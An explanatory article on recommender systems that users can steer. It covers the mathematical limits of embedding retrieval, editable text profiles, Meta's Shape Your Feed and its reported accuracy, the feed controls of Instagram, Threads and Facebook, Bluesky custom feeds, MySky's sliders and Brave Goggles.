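A quota such as "half cooking, half football" describes the feed as a whole, but v scores each item separately. An embedding halfway between the two subjects, (0.5, 0.5), gives the stadium food review 0.60, the match report 0.50 and the recipe 0.45. The item that mixes both subjects ranks first, and the formula doesn't track how many items of each subject are in the feed. Carroll and colleagues leave such requests to future work. A platform could split the request in two and alternate between the results, but it would first have to recognise that the user was asking for a quota.

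### What a fixed number of dimensions rules out

There is also a mathematical limit, which no amount of training can remove. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers an embedding needs if every possible set of k items, out of a stock of n, is to be the top result of some request. They required a margin: each item in the set must beat each item outside it by at least 2γ. For embeddings with d numbers, scaled to length one, they proved that:

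C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

Here C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k items. The proof limits how many request embeddings can fit in the space. Any two different sets each contain an item that the other lacks. The request for each set must clearly prefer its own item to the other set's item, so the two request embeddings must lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the request embeddings therefore don't overlap, and they fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. The large ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so it can hold at most that many small balls.

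With two numbers per embedding and γ = 0.1, at most 11² = 121 different sets of items can be the top results. Seventeen items form 136 pairs, so at least one pair can never be the top two results, whatever the user types. The formula requires at least 425 numbers per embedding for sets of 100 out of a million items, and at least 6,177 for sets of 1,000 out of a billion. Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

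The number of dimensions needed depends heavily on the margin. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, cite an older result that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for every set of k items, however large the stock, if any margin above zero will do. 71 dimensions would therefore cover every possible screen of 35 posts. But the margins can be extremely small. For pairs out of a million items, the known construction guarantees only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, far below what ordinary computer arithmetic can resolve. Bangachev and colleagues also proved that the best possible margin needs a number of dimensions that grows in proportion to k × log(n/k), where n is the number of items in stock. Doubling the stock therefore adds little to the requirement, while doubling the number of results that must be exactly right roughly doubles it.

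Users don't ask for arbitrary sets, though. Films about cooking resemble each other, so an embedding model will place them together. The theorem is more relevant to requests that combine unrelated traits, but Weller and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used to predict which kinds of request will fail.

In practice, embedding models fail long before they reach this limit. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short lists of people's likes and asked questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct answers. The best embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the answers in their top 100 results. They also failed on a version with only 46 lists, although 12 numbers per embedding are enough to represent every pair in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 lists, answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

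In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on 20 search datasets. They kept the document embeddings fixed and calculated the best possible embedding for each query. On nearly every dataset, these query embeddings found at least 95% of the right documents, while trained models rarely found more than 50%. On one group of datasets, a large model found 98% of the right documents for queries in its training data but only 25% for new queries.

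So the main obstacle for a system like CTRL-Rec is probably turning an unfamiliar sentence into the right list of numbers. Training on more varied requests may fix that, but adding dimensions won't. Retrieval also doesn't need to be as accurate as these tests suggest, because it can fetch a few thousand candidates for a slower model to rank.

### Editing a profile instead

In CTRL-Rec, the user types a request without seeing what the system has already inferred about them. Filip Radlinski and colleagues proposed in 2022 that recommenders show users these inferences as a text profile they can correct, and *TEARS* (Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert, 2024) turned the proposal into a working recommender.

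TEARS has a language model summarise a user's ratings in about 200 words. One network turns the summary into an embedding, another does the same for the ratings themselves, and the system blends the two:

blend = α × text embedding + (1 − α) × behaviour embedding

α ranges from 0, where only behaviour counts, to 1, where only the text does. The user can change it at any time, much like w_control. One version was tested on Netflix ratings for recall, a measure of how many of the films a user went on to like appear in the top 20. It scored 0.515 with behaviour alone, 0.483 with text alone and 0.518 with the best blend. A summary adds a little to the ratings but can't replace them. Edits to it had more effect as α rose, so users who want the most control have to give up some accuracy.

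CCBR, a system by Öncel and colleagues, goes further and represents the user entirely by the text profile. A model that can process video, images or sound describes each item without being given its title, and a language model combines the descriptions into a profile. The researchers train the profile's embedding to align with the one an ordinary recommender would infer from the user's behaviour, so that the ordinary recommender can score items. If a user deletes horror from the profile, the system recommends fewer horror films.

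Öncel and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as modest. That is fair for films, where CCBR scored 3% to 6% below the seven ordinary recommenders they compared it with. For music it scored 9% to 32% below them, perhaps because taste in songs is harder to put into words. Writing a profile takes 10 to 13 seconds. Embedding it then takes about 20 milliseconds, and scoring the items takes less than one millisecond.

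A profile suits lasting preferences, and it lets users find and remove mistaken inferences they would never have thought to mention in a request. It is clumsy for a passing wish like "something light tonight", because users have to edit a description of their whole taste and remember to change it back. Zhou and colleagues found that rewriting the whole profile to fit a new preference worked better than adding a sentence at the end, probably because the old text could contradict the addition.

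Language models or the researchers wrote the edits in all three studies, so the results show how the recommenders respond to a well-made edit, but not whether people would make one. CLEAR, the Meta system, has real users, but it shows them a list of short interests instead of a paragraph. In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. CLEAR stores users' additions and removals separately from its own inferences and gives these edits priority until the user changes them, so later clicks can't restore an interest that someone has deleted.

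## Meta's Shape Your Feed: a language model that re-ranks by the user's stated interests

*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta engineers have tried on live traffic. It runs a language model while putting the feed together, whereas CTRL-Rec runs its large language model before the user types a request and handles the request with two fast embedding models. Meta's model compares candidate posts with a text profile of what the user has asked for, and the system then removes some posts and reorders the rest.

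A language model should handle exclusions like "no football" better than embeddings do. But it is slow, so Meta uses it only at the end of ranking, after faster models have narrowed down the candidates.

### From a tap to a text profile

The quickest way to give feedback is to tap a "pill", a short option attached to a post. Platforms usually offer the same few options on every post, such as "spam". In Shape Your Feed, a language model analyzes the post and writes options for it that name a sub-topic or a style. For the stadium food review described earlier, the options might be "less football" and "fewer restaurant reviews". Either one gives the reason that "Not interested" leaves out, so the system can demote football without also demoting cooking.

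Users can also pick suggested topics or write their own on a settings page. Or they can ask Meta AI, the company's assistant, by text or voice. A message to the assistant may mix a request about the feed with an ordinary question, so a language model first splits it into separate tasks.

Asking the assistant to change the feed is different from mentioning an interest in passing. Meta (2025) announced that it would use conversations with its AI features to personalise recommendations, so someone who chats about hiking may get more posts about it. This is still inference from behaviour, even though the person put the interest into words, because they didn't ask to see more hiking posts.

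After each piece of feedback, language models update the profile, which records in words what the user likes and dislikes, and how strongly. They merge duplicates, emphasise topics that keep coming up, delete entries that a new request contradicts, and add related interests. Deleting contradictions should help, since Zhou and colleagues found that rewriting a profile worked better than adding a sentence to the old one. Adding related interests is riskier because the user never asked for them. Someone who wants more cooking could end up with kitchen gadgets in their profile.

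Xu and colleagues describe the profile as persistent and editable, and it does carry over between sessions. They also mention a "retention window" without giving its length, so a request apparently expires eventually.

### Fetching posts and scoring them

Shape Your Feed also draws on a second supply of posts, separate from those that retrieval fetches. When a profile gains a new positive interest, the system searches the platform for matching posts, scores them with a lightweight engagement model and stores the highest-scoring ones. This happens in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait. The next time the feed loads, the system mixes some of the stored posts with the usual candidates.

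The user therefore chooses the subject, but the system uses predicted engagement to select which posts about it enter the store. Someone who asks for more political news could get the posts most likely to start an argument, because the language model can't rank the calmer ones that the first search left out.

The language model also can't use posts the way a recommender stores them, mostly as codes and embeddings. The system first turns these into words, such as a list of topics and some details about the creator, and puts them into a prompt with the user's profile. The model then scores all the candidates in one pass, giving positive scores to posts that fit a stated interest and negative scores to posts that fit a stated dislike. The score can't reflect a detail that the description leaves out.

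Meta does this with Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter version of its open-weight model. One pass takes 323 milliseconds, which is long for a feed, but most of that time overlaps with other work. Xu and colleagues report that the whole system lengthened the critical path, the chain of steps that determines how long the user waits, by only 0.043%.

The researchers trained the model in two stages. First, several larger open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-VL, judged whether posts fitted users' profiles, and their majority judgment became the label. The small model learned to reproduce these labels and short explanations for them. This is distillation, as in CTRL-Rec, except that the small model is still a language model. The second stage used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one.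 Some pairs came from real users who had dismissed a post or pressed "Show less". Because users rarely do either, the larger models supplied more pairs.

### The weight α and the threshold

The system now has two numbers for each post, its fit with the profile and its predicted engagement. It removes every post whose fit is below a threshold, τ, and sorts the rest by:

final score = α × fit with profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

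When α is 0, the profile affects only which posts the system adds or removes. When α is 1, engagement no longer affects the order. The example below uses invented numbers for a user whose profile lists birdwatching as an interest and political arguments as a dislike.

| Post | Fit | Engagement | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A friend's holiday photo | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
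| A thread on identifying birds | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| A political taunt | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

When α is 0.1, the taunt ranks first, even though the user has asked for less of this kind of content and the model has correctly identified it. At 0.3 it falls to second, and at 0.5 to last. Setting the threshold τ to −0.5 removes the taunt whatever the value of α, while setting it to −0.7 leaves the taunt in the ranking.

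Meta sets both numbers. Xu and colleagues treat them as parameters of the ranking stage and don't publish their values. Users can decide what their profile contains, but not how much it affects the ranking. This is a product choice, since the formula would allow a platform to offer a slider for α. TEARS, the film recommender with an editable summary, lets users adjust its version of α.

The formula is equivalent to CTRL-Rec's. Dividing it by 1 − α leaves the order unchanged and gives engagement + α/(1 − α) × fit, so an α of 0.1 corresponds to a control weight of one ninth, and an α of 0.5 to a weight of 1. Even if Meta published α, it would not fully determine how much the profile affects the ranking, because that also depends on how widely each score varies. This is probably why Carroll and colleagues got better results by combining ranks.

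Some blending makes sense because a profile covers only a small part of what a person likes. But the engagement term can include goals that users might not choose. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a page explaining how Instagram orders posts from followed accounts, lists predictions such as how likely the user is to like a post or send it to a friend. It also lists how likely the first post is to keep the user in the feed for the rest of the session.

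The threshold needs care because users have no way of knowing when the model wrongly removes a post. They can see a wrongly promoted post, perhaps with an explanation such as "Because you asked for more" of some topic, and can object. The threshold also has to be low enough to keep posts unrelated to the profile, which make up nearly the whole feed.

### What an accuracy of 98.85% means

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model could tell if a post matched a user's profile, using labels from the larger models as the reference. The model's accuracy was 98.85%. About four in five of the posts it marked as matches were also labeled as matches by the larger models (79.16% precision), and it found about four in five of all the posts they labeled as matches (79.41% recall).

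These three numbers together show how rare matches were. Let p be the share of posts that match. The model makes two kinds of error:

- It misses (1 − 0.7941) × p = 0.206p of the posts.
- It wrongly marks 0.7941p × (1/0.7916 − 1) = 0.209p of them as matches.

The errors add up to 0.415p, which must equal 1 − 0.9885 = 0.0115, so p = 0.0115 / 0.415 ≈ 0.028. Only about 2.8% of the posts matched, so a program that always answered "no match" would have been about 97.2% accurate.

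Out of 10,000 posts, about 277 would match. The model would find 220 of them, miss 57 and wrongly mark 58 other posts as matches. It would make 115 errors, compared with 277 for the program that marks every post as a non-match, so the model is clearly useful. But precision and recall describe its performance much better than the 98.85% accuracy given in the paper's abstract.

The apparent jump in accuracy from 84% before training to 99% after it is a poor guide to what the training achieved. Given a few examples in its prompt, the ordinary Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 83.84%, a precision of 47.06% and a recall of 60.22%. The same calculation gives a match rate of 15% for these figures, although the paper indicates that the models faced the same kind of test data. At a match rate of 2.8%, this precision and recall would mean an accuracy of about 97%. Perhaps the untrained model often gave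 answers in the wrong format, which lowered only its accuracy, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

A bigger limitation of this test is that larger language models produced the labels, so it partly measures how well the small model imitates its teachers. Xu and colleagues say the larger models agreed with people 96% of the time on a separate benchmark. That figure has the same problem as the accuracy, because two raters who label nearly everything "no match" will nearly always agree.

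The better test used 1,029 examples that people had labelled. The reported percentages fit a set with 87 matches, and the counts below are based on that number. The last row, added for comparison, shows a program that always predicts no match.

| Model | Matches found, out of 87 | Wrongly marked as matches | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, trained for the task | 65 | 21 | 95.8% |
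| Llama 3 70B | 43 | 12 | 94.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43 | 90 | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33 | 390 | 56.9% |
| Always "no match" | 0 | 0 | 91.5% |

The trained model had a precision of 75.6% and a recall of 74.7%. Training on the task clearly helped, since the model found about 50% more matches than an untrained model nearly nine times its size, with only nine more false alarms. With only 87 matches, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 83%.

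Matches made up 8.5% of this test, three times the share in the other test, so precision was higher than it would be in a feed where matches are rarer. The model wrongly marked 21 of the 942 posts that didn't match, or 2.2%. At that rate, in a feed where only 2.8% of posts matched, it would correctly mark 207 out of 10,000 posts and wrongly mark 217, so about half of its matches would be wrong. The human-labelled examples may have been harder than ordinary posts, in which case its precision in a real feed would be better than that.

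Neither test gives separate results for likes and dislikes. Removing posts depends entirely on recognising dislikes, so it is unknown how often the system removes a post the user would have wanted.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether Meta's existing ranking signals captured what users had asked for. These signals include the predicted probability that a user will press "Show more" or "Show less" on a post. The researchers compared the 90th percentile of each prediction, which only a tenth of posts exceed, between posts that matched the user's profile and posts that didn't. For "Show less" it was 0.208 for matching posts and 0.199 for the others, a tiny difference, and matching posts should have had the lower value. For "Show more" it was 0.289 for matching posts and 0.212 for the others. Xu and colleagues dismiss this difference too, but the value for matching posts is more than a third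 higher. The existing predictions seem to have carried some information about what people wanted, though hardly any about what they wanted to avoid.

### The live test

Xu and colleagues then ran an A/B test on a random sample of adult users in the United States and Canada. The test lasted several months, long enough for the novelty to wear off and for early profile entries to expire. One group had the ordinary ranking and the usual fixed feedback options. A second had the full system, and a third had the new options written for each post but not the re-ranking or the extra candidates. Users could state preferences only by tapping an option, so the test did not cover typed requests, the settings page or the assistant.

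The table shows changes relative to the ordinary ranking. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Measure | New options only | Full system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks on the interface | +3.30%* | +2.90%* |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% | −1.70%* |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% | −2.74%* |
| Consumption of new interests | −0.029% | +0.16%* |

People preferred the tailored options, which received 76% of taps when shown beside fixed ones in the same style. But the options alone did not significantly improve the feed, so people disliked fewer posts because Meta acted on their feedback, not merely because they had a new way to complain.

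The test can't show which action helped, because the comparison group had none of them. Xu and colleagues nonetheless credit removing and re-ranking posts for the fall in dislikes, and the extra candidates for the rise in new interests. The researchers who tested Instagram's CLEAR removed its mechanisms one after another, which gives a better idea of what each contributes.

A 2.74% fall means that for every 1,000 posts people would have disliked, they disliked about 973. That is small for an average user, but most people probably gave little or no feedback, and according to the paper, the system mostly leaves their ranking as it was. Suppose one person in twenty tapped an option and only their feeds changed. If they normally disliked posts as often as everyone else, their dislikes would have to fall by 55% to produce the overall result. People who use feedback options probably dislike more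 posts than average, so the real drop among them would be smaller, but could still be noticeable. Results for active users alone would have shown how large it was.

The choice of measures also favours the system. Meta trained the model partly on dismissals, so it should do best on that measure, and some dismissals are accidental taps. The measure of new interests, which tracks whether people take up unfamiliar subjects and stay with them, rose by only 0.16%.

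The paper doesn't report total time spent, how often people came back, likes and comments, or user satisfaction, so readers can't tell whether following users' wishes reduced viewing time. Its conclusion states that the system improves engagement, but only the clicks and the small rise in new interests could support this. Meta could have surveyed users, as it already does on another product. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers "How well does this video match your interests?" within the video feed.

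### The controls Meta has released

Xu and colleagues don't say which product ran the test, referring only to a "host app". Meta has released several controls that resemble parts of the system and go well beyond what the company offered a few years ago. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, which temporarily raised or lowered the ranking score of a post and others like it.

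Instagram's Your Algorithm came first. It launched in December 2025 for Reels, the app's short videos, and reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed on June 10, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), a page the company has kept updating. Users see an AI-written summary of the topics that shape their recommendations and can type in subjects they want more or less of. A change made in one place applies throughout the app. Posts that appear because of a listed interest can carry a label such as "From Running", which links back to the settings.

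Threads, Meta's app for short text posts, took a more public approach. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (February 2026) describes how users can write a post that begins "Dear Algo" and names what they want to see more or less of. The request changes their feed for three days. Anyone who reposts it gets the same change, so users can copy requests they like. But someone who wants fewer posts about weight loss may not want to use the feature, because anyone can read the request, including their followers.

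A request can also affect the feed after the three-day limit. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, explained in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that if users engage with a lot of the posts they requested, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing similar ones. A request for more basketball during the playoffs can therefore have a lasting effect, but a request for less of something probably can't, because a user who sees fewer posts on a subject has fewer chances to reject them.

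Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026) announced a more personal version, Your Algo, in June. The Keyword reported that Your Algo keeps requests private and lets users choose whether they last one, three or seven days. It started in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. The short limits suit a sports final or a television series that someone hasn't caught up with, but a user who always wants to avoid a subject would have to renew the request every week.

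Facebook's Your Algorithm, launched on October 13, 2026, is the closest to the system in the paper. Users can add or remove topics for the main feed and Reels, or describe in their own words what they want. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook may also ask people who press "Interested" or "Not interested" what they liked or disliked about the post. The feed can then change within the same session, according to a company statement quoted in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026).

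*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) notes that, by Meta's own account, Facebook combines users' written instructions with its existing signals rather than treating them as strict rules. In effect, this is a blend like the one in the formula, with a weight that Meta chooses. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, argues that a user's explicit correction should remain in effect despite their later behaviour.

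TikTok's Manage Topics gives users a slider for each of a set list of broad subjects, such as sports or travel, to see more or less of it, instead of having them describe what they want in sentences. The system doesn't need to interpret a request, and users can see their settings at a glance. But a slider can't express Trattner's example, "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos", which involves a source, a subject and a format. According to TikTok, the sliders also can't remove a subject entirely, though a separate keyword filter lets users exclude particular words.

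### Requests that Instagram turns down

The most common complaint about Your Algorithm is that users can't ask it for posts from people they follow. When the main-feed version came out, Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* reported that typing in "posts from people I follow" returned the message "no results found". The control accepted subjects such as "rescue dogs" or "parenting humor", but not a group of people. When Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, later showed prototypes that would make the control easier to reach, the most popular comments asked for this option, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026).

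In a post quoted by Social Media Today, Mosseri acknowledged that following accounts was once a meaningful way for people to shape their feeds, until recommendations took over and "that tool quietly stopped working". According to Engadget, he said this happened because people had moved their personal moments to stories and private messages, so a feed of friends' posts would no longer be interesting.

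Users can get some of what they want from other Instagram features. The app has a separate Following feed, and Meta's *User Control*, a list of the company's settings, includes an option to "snooze" suggested posts for 30 days. Users can also mark accounts as favorites to give their posts priority in the main feed, but they have to choose each account individually. To exclude something firmly, they can add it to a list of hidden words. A vegetarian, for example, can hide suggested posts with "steak" in the caption or hashtags.

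Social Media Today's reporter predicted that people would hardly use Your Algorithm because most want an app that works without setup. The prototypes partly address this. One brings up the control when the user pulls down on the feed, and another adds "more" and "less" buttons beneath each video. Mosseri warned that some of the prototypes might not work out. He also told users Instagram was working on support for requests about people, moods and types of content.

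## Rankings written by others: Bluesky feeds, MySky and Brave Goggles

Instagram users can influence the company's ranking by indicating what they like, but they can't replace it with someone else's. Since 2023, Bluesky, a social network for short posts much like X, has let anyone write a custom feed and offer it to everyone else. Bluesky's *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023) explained that users who dislike Discover, the company's own recommendations, can remove it and use a stranger's feed instead.

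Researchers use "middleware" to mean independent software that sits between a platform and its users and filters or ranks content for them. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) calls Bluesky's custom feeds the first large-scale example of middleware for recommendation.

### How a custom feed works

A custom feed is a program on a server that usually has nothing to do with Bluesky. AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, a developer guide to the open standard on which Bluesky runs, sets out what happens when someone opens one:

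1. The user's app asks Bluesky's server for the feed.
2. Bluesky's server looks up which outside server runs the feed and sends it a request. The request carries a digital signature, so the outside server knows which user is asking.
3. The outside server returns a list of post identifiers, in the order it has chosen.
4. Bluesky's server fills in the text, pictures, names and like counts, and sends the finished feed to the app.

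The list in the third step contains only codes that point to posts, so the outside server doesn't have to store pictures or display anything. longform.social's *Building a Custom Bluesky Feed, Part 1* describes a feed for triathletes whose first version looked for posts containing "triathlon" or "swimbikerun". That version caught many irrelevant posts and missed many relevant ones, so the developer wrote a proper feed server.

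The server can find posts to choose from in the firehose, a public stream Bluesky provides of everything people publish on the network, including likes and follows. A feed's author can store as much of it as the feed needs. According to the guide, most feeds can delete anything older than 48 hours.

This gives the author control over retrieval as well as ranking. Closed platforms don't give outsiders a full supply of posts or a place in the app to show a different selection. A browser extension can rearrange someone's X or Facebook feed after it arrives, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, it can only work with what the platform's recommender has already picked. Most people also use these services through phone apps, where extensions don't run.

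The rules behind custom feeds range from very simple to fairly sophisticated. Joshi's *Greensky* describes a climate feed that takes posts from people who have signed up to a list, keeps those containing certain keywords and shows them in chronological order. The Paper Skygest feed, built by two researchers at Cornell Tech, finds scientific content posted by a user's network. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) reports that the feed has more than 1,000 daily users.

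The most popular feed by an outsider, For You, works much like GroupLens did in 1994. foryou.club's *Bluesky For You feed playground* explains that it finds the posts a user has liked, then other people who liked the same posts, then whatever else those people liked. The page also has adjustable settings, one of which penalises posts that are popular with everyone:

new score = score / popularity^penalty

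Suppose one post has a score of 8 and 400 likes, and another has a score of 3 and 25 likes. (The numbers are invented, and likes stand in for popularity.) With a penalty of 0, the first post ranks higher, 8 to 3. With a penalty of 0.5, each score is divided by the square root of the post's likes, giving 8/20 = 0.4 and 3/5 = 0.6, so the second post ranks higher. A low penalty favours posts that are popular across the whole network, while a high one favours posts that mainly appeal to people with the user's tastes.

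Open platforms also help researchers. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (*Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment that gave participants altered Bluesky feeds for eight weeks. On a closed platform, researchers would need either the company's cooperation or a browser extension.

### How many feeds exist and who uses them

Bluesky now has more than 100,000 custom feeds, but most have hardly any audience. In January 2026 Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 feeds by 41,955 creators. About 44% of the feeds had no likes. Among the rest, the median was 3 likes, 77% had ten or fewer, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

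Zhou and colleagues counted likes because the network doesn't show who has pinned or opened a feed. Likes are a rough guide, since some people use a feed without liking it and others like it and never return. The For You feed had about 53,800 likes in November 2026, according to bskycheck's *Top Bluesky Custom Feeds This Week*, while Willison, in *Serving the For You feed*, puts its users at around 72,000. Graze, a tool for building feeds, advertises 12 million users in its *Bluesky Custom Feeds*. That is more than used Bluesky's mobile app in an average month this spring, so the figure presumably covers everyone who has ever loaded a feed made with the tool.

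A feed with a small audience can still be a success. Some of the creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed had built a feed for themselves and only later realised that others could use it. The researchers distinguish creators who want to deliver useful posts, and often leave a feed alone once it works, from those who want to bring a community together. One creator in the second group compared their role to that of a librarian who keeps the place tidy and welcoming. Among feeds whose creators also post in them, the median was about 12 likes, reposts and replies per post, compared with 1.6 among other feeds. Active creators may attract that activity, but creators may also put more work into feeds that are already lively.

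Most feeds rely on keywords, and most creators build them with one of a few free or cheap tools. These tools can be hard to use because filters often consist of regular expressions, a compact code for matching patterns in text. Some creators admitted that they didn't fully understand their own filters, and one tried to touch the settings as little as possible. Someone who picks a feed because they trust its creator may therefore be relying on a rule that the creator doesn't fully understand.

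Bluesky also keeps some advantages for itself. Discover can draw on clicks and views, which don't appear in the public stream. One creator said Bluesky had recently begun to share such data with feed developers, which made "real recommendation work" possible. A better feed could replace Discover, but its author would have to find the audience. Creators complained that new users don't learn that custom feeds exist, and that the app's list of top feeds had barely changed in two years.

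### Attie

In March 2026, Bluesky announced an AI assistant called Attie to make feeds easier to build. Users describe the posts they want, and a coding agent builds the feed. Slashdot's *Bluesky's Newest Product* quotes one of the company's examples, a request for electronic music and experimental sound "from people in my network". This request would take several rules in an ordinary feed builder, and a keyword filter would miss any musician who posts a track without naming the genre.

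Tangermann (2026) reported in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI* that the vast majority of users seemed opposed to Attie. MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* suggested that Attie might not find an audience on Bluesky itself. Attie is a separate app, so nobody has to use it. In September 2026 it was still in testing, and users couldn't reach it from the main Bluesky app.

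In July, Bluesky moved beyond feeds by adding Quests, a research mode that analyses trends and communities on the network, according to Begeek's *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (2026). heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026) reports a further expansion in October. No figures are available on how many feeds people have made with Attie. Academic tools such as Bonsai also build feeds, but do more to help people work out what they want.

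### MySky's control panel

Most custom feeds offer a single ranking that users can't change, but MySky lets users adjust its ranking with sliders. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University run the project. They used to call it GreenEarth, to match the name "Bluesky". Stray (2026) explained in *GreenEarth is now MySky* that they renamed it because most people thought it was a feed about climate change.

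The settings follow the stages of an ordinary recommender. A time window determines how old posts can be, from a few hours to a week. Four sliders then divide the feed's supply of posts among its sources, and their shares have to add up to 100%. A screenshot published by DiResta and Kramer shows these settings:

- people the user follows: 30%
- posts that those people liked: 20%
- authors and topics the user has liked: 25%
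- posts popular across the network: 25%

Raising one share lowers the others. Suppose a user moves the first slider from 30% to 65% to see more posts from friends. That leaves 35% for the other three sources, which had 70% between them. If MySky shrinks them in proportion, each is halved, to 10%, 12.5% and 12.5%. In a pool of 200 candidates, posts from followed accounts would rise from 60 to 130, and popular posts would fall from 50 to 25. Because the total is fixed, users have to decide what to see less of, which they don't have to do with a "show more" button.

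After collecting the candidates, MySky scores each one on how likely the user is to engage with it and on how constructive it is. A two-tower model predicts engagement. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), the constructiveness classifiers look for qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and personal experience, and count scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity against a post. An angry post can still score well if it gives reasons.

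Both weights are 0.5 by default. A third slider, for politics, is set to 1.0, which suggests that it multiplies the scores of political posts and leaves them unchanged at that value. The table below assumes this, and also that MySky adds the two weighted scores. The posts and their scores are invented.

| Post | Engaging | Constructive | Default | Constructive weight at 0.1 | Politics at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
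| A reasoned post on the school budget | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| A thread on identifying birds | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| A political taunt | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

By default the taunt comes last. If the user turns constructiveness down to 0.1, it comes first, as it might in a feed that ranks by engagement. Turning politics down instead puts the bird post first, but it also halves the score of the school budget post. A user who is tired of taunts but still wants political news would do better to raise the weight on constructiveness than to change the politics slider. People could easily pick the wrong slider, since both seem likely to make the feed calmer.

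The last stage penalizes repeated authors and repeated topics. The author penalty has the same purpose as the one on X. The topic penalty can prevent one news story from filling the screen even when dozens of people are posting about it. A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and how each part of the ranking affected its position, so users can check whether a setting did what they expected.

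MySky doesn't yet accept typed requests, but the AT Protocol article *MySky* (Stray, September 2026) says a language model that scores posts against a user's description is coming soon.

Stray reported more than 60,000 daily MySky users in late August, and the September announcements repeat that number. *Bluesky in numbers* (bskycheck, 2026) counted 1,102,317 active Bluesky accounts on October 24. MySky's share would then be about 5%, but the true share is probably lower because the count relies on public records, which show who posted or liked something but not who only read.

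The project hasn't published how many MySky users move the sliders. The subtitle of the Tech and Social Cohesion article says "Thousands of people are curating their algorithmic feed with MySky", but that may include people who open the feed without adjusting it. Few people on the large platforms use the controls they have. MySky's users might do so more often, since they sought out a feed known for its controls. But if most leave the panel alone, they are getting the balance that Stray and DiResta's team chose. They would still have chosen that team over Bluesky's engineers, and could see its priorities, but they would be choosing who sets the ranking more than setting it themselves.

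### The same idea in search

Search engines rank too, and a few let users change the order. Brave, the company that makes the Brave browser, introduced Goggles in its search engine in June 2022. A Goggle is a public text file of rules, which anyone can write and host on a code-sharing site such as GitHub. Once its author has submitted it to Brave, other people can apply it to their own searches. The rules boost, demote or discard pages, mostly by matching their web addresses. Here is a short one for birdwatchers, with invented sites:

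```
! name: Birds without the shops
! public: true
$boost=3,site=birdclub.example
$downrank=2,site=binocular-shop.example
$discard,site=top-ten-lists.example
```

The lines with exclamation marks describe the file, and the other three are instructions. On an invented list of results for "how to identify a warbler", they might have this effect:

| Usual position | Result | Instruction | New position |
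| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A list of the ten best bird apps | Discard | Removed |
| 2 | A shop that sells binoculars | Demote | 3 |
| 3 | A museum's guide to warblers | None | 2 |
| 4 | A discussion on the bird club's forum | Boost | 1 |

A higher number means a stronger push, but how many places a page moves depends on how close the original scores were. If the file also contained a line with only `$discard`, Brave would remove every page that no other rule mentioned, leaving a search engine that covers only approved sites. Brave applies the rules to a wider pool of candidates than the results it would normally show, so a page that ranks far down can reach the top, but only if it is in that pool.

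Among the early Goggles, one removed Pinterest from search results, and another left out the thousand most visited websites so that smaller ones could appear. The media-rating company AllSides supplied two more, one favouring news from the left and the other favouring news from the right.

A Bluesky feed's author runs a server that receives a request each time someone opens the feed, and can use any method to pick the posts. A Goggle's author only writes rules, which Brave runs, so the author doesn't pay for computing or learn who searched for what. However, the author is limited to what the rules can express. For example, a rule can easily boost a particular site, but it can't boost pages that explain their reasoning unless the author lists those pages by hand.

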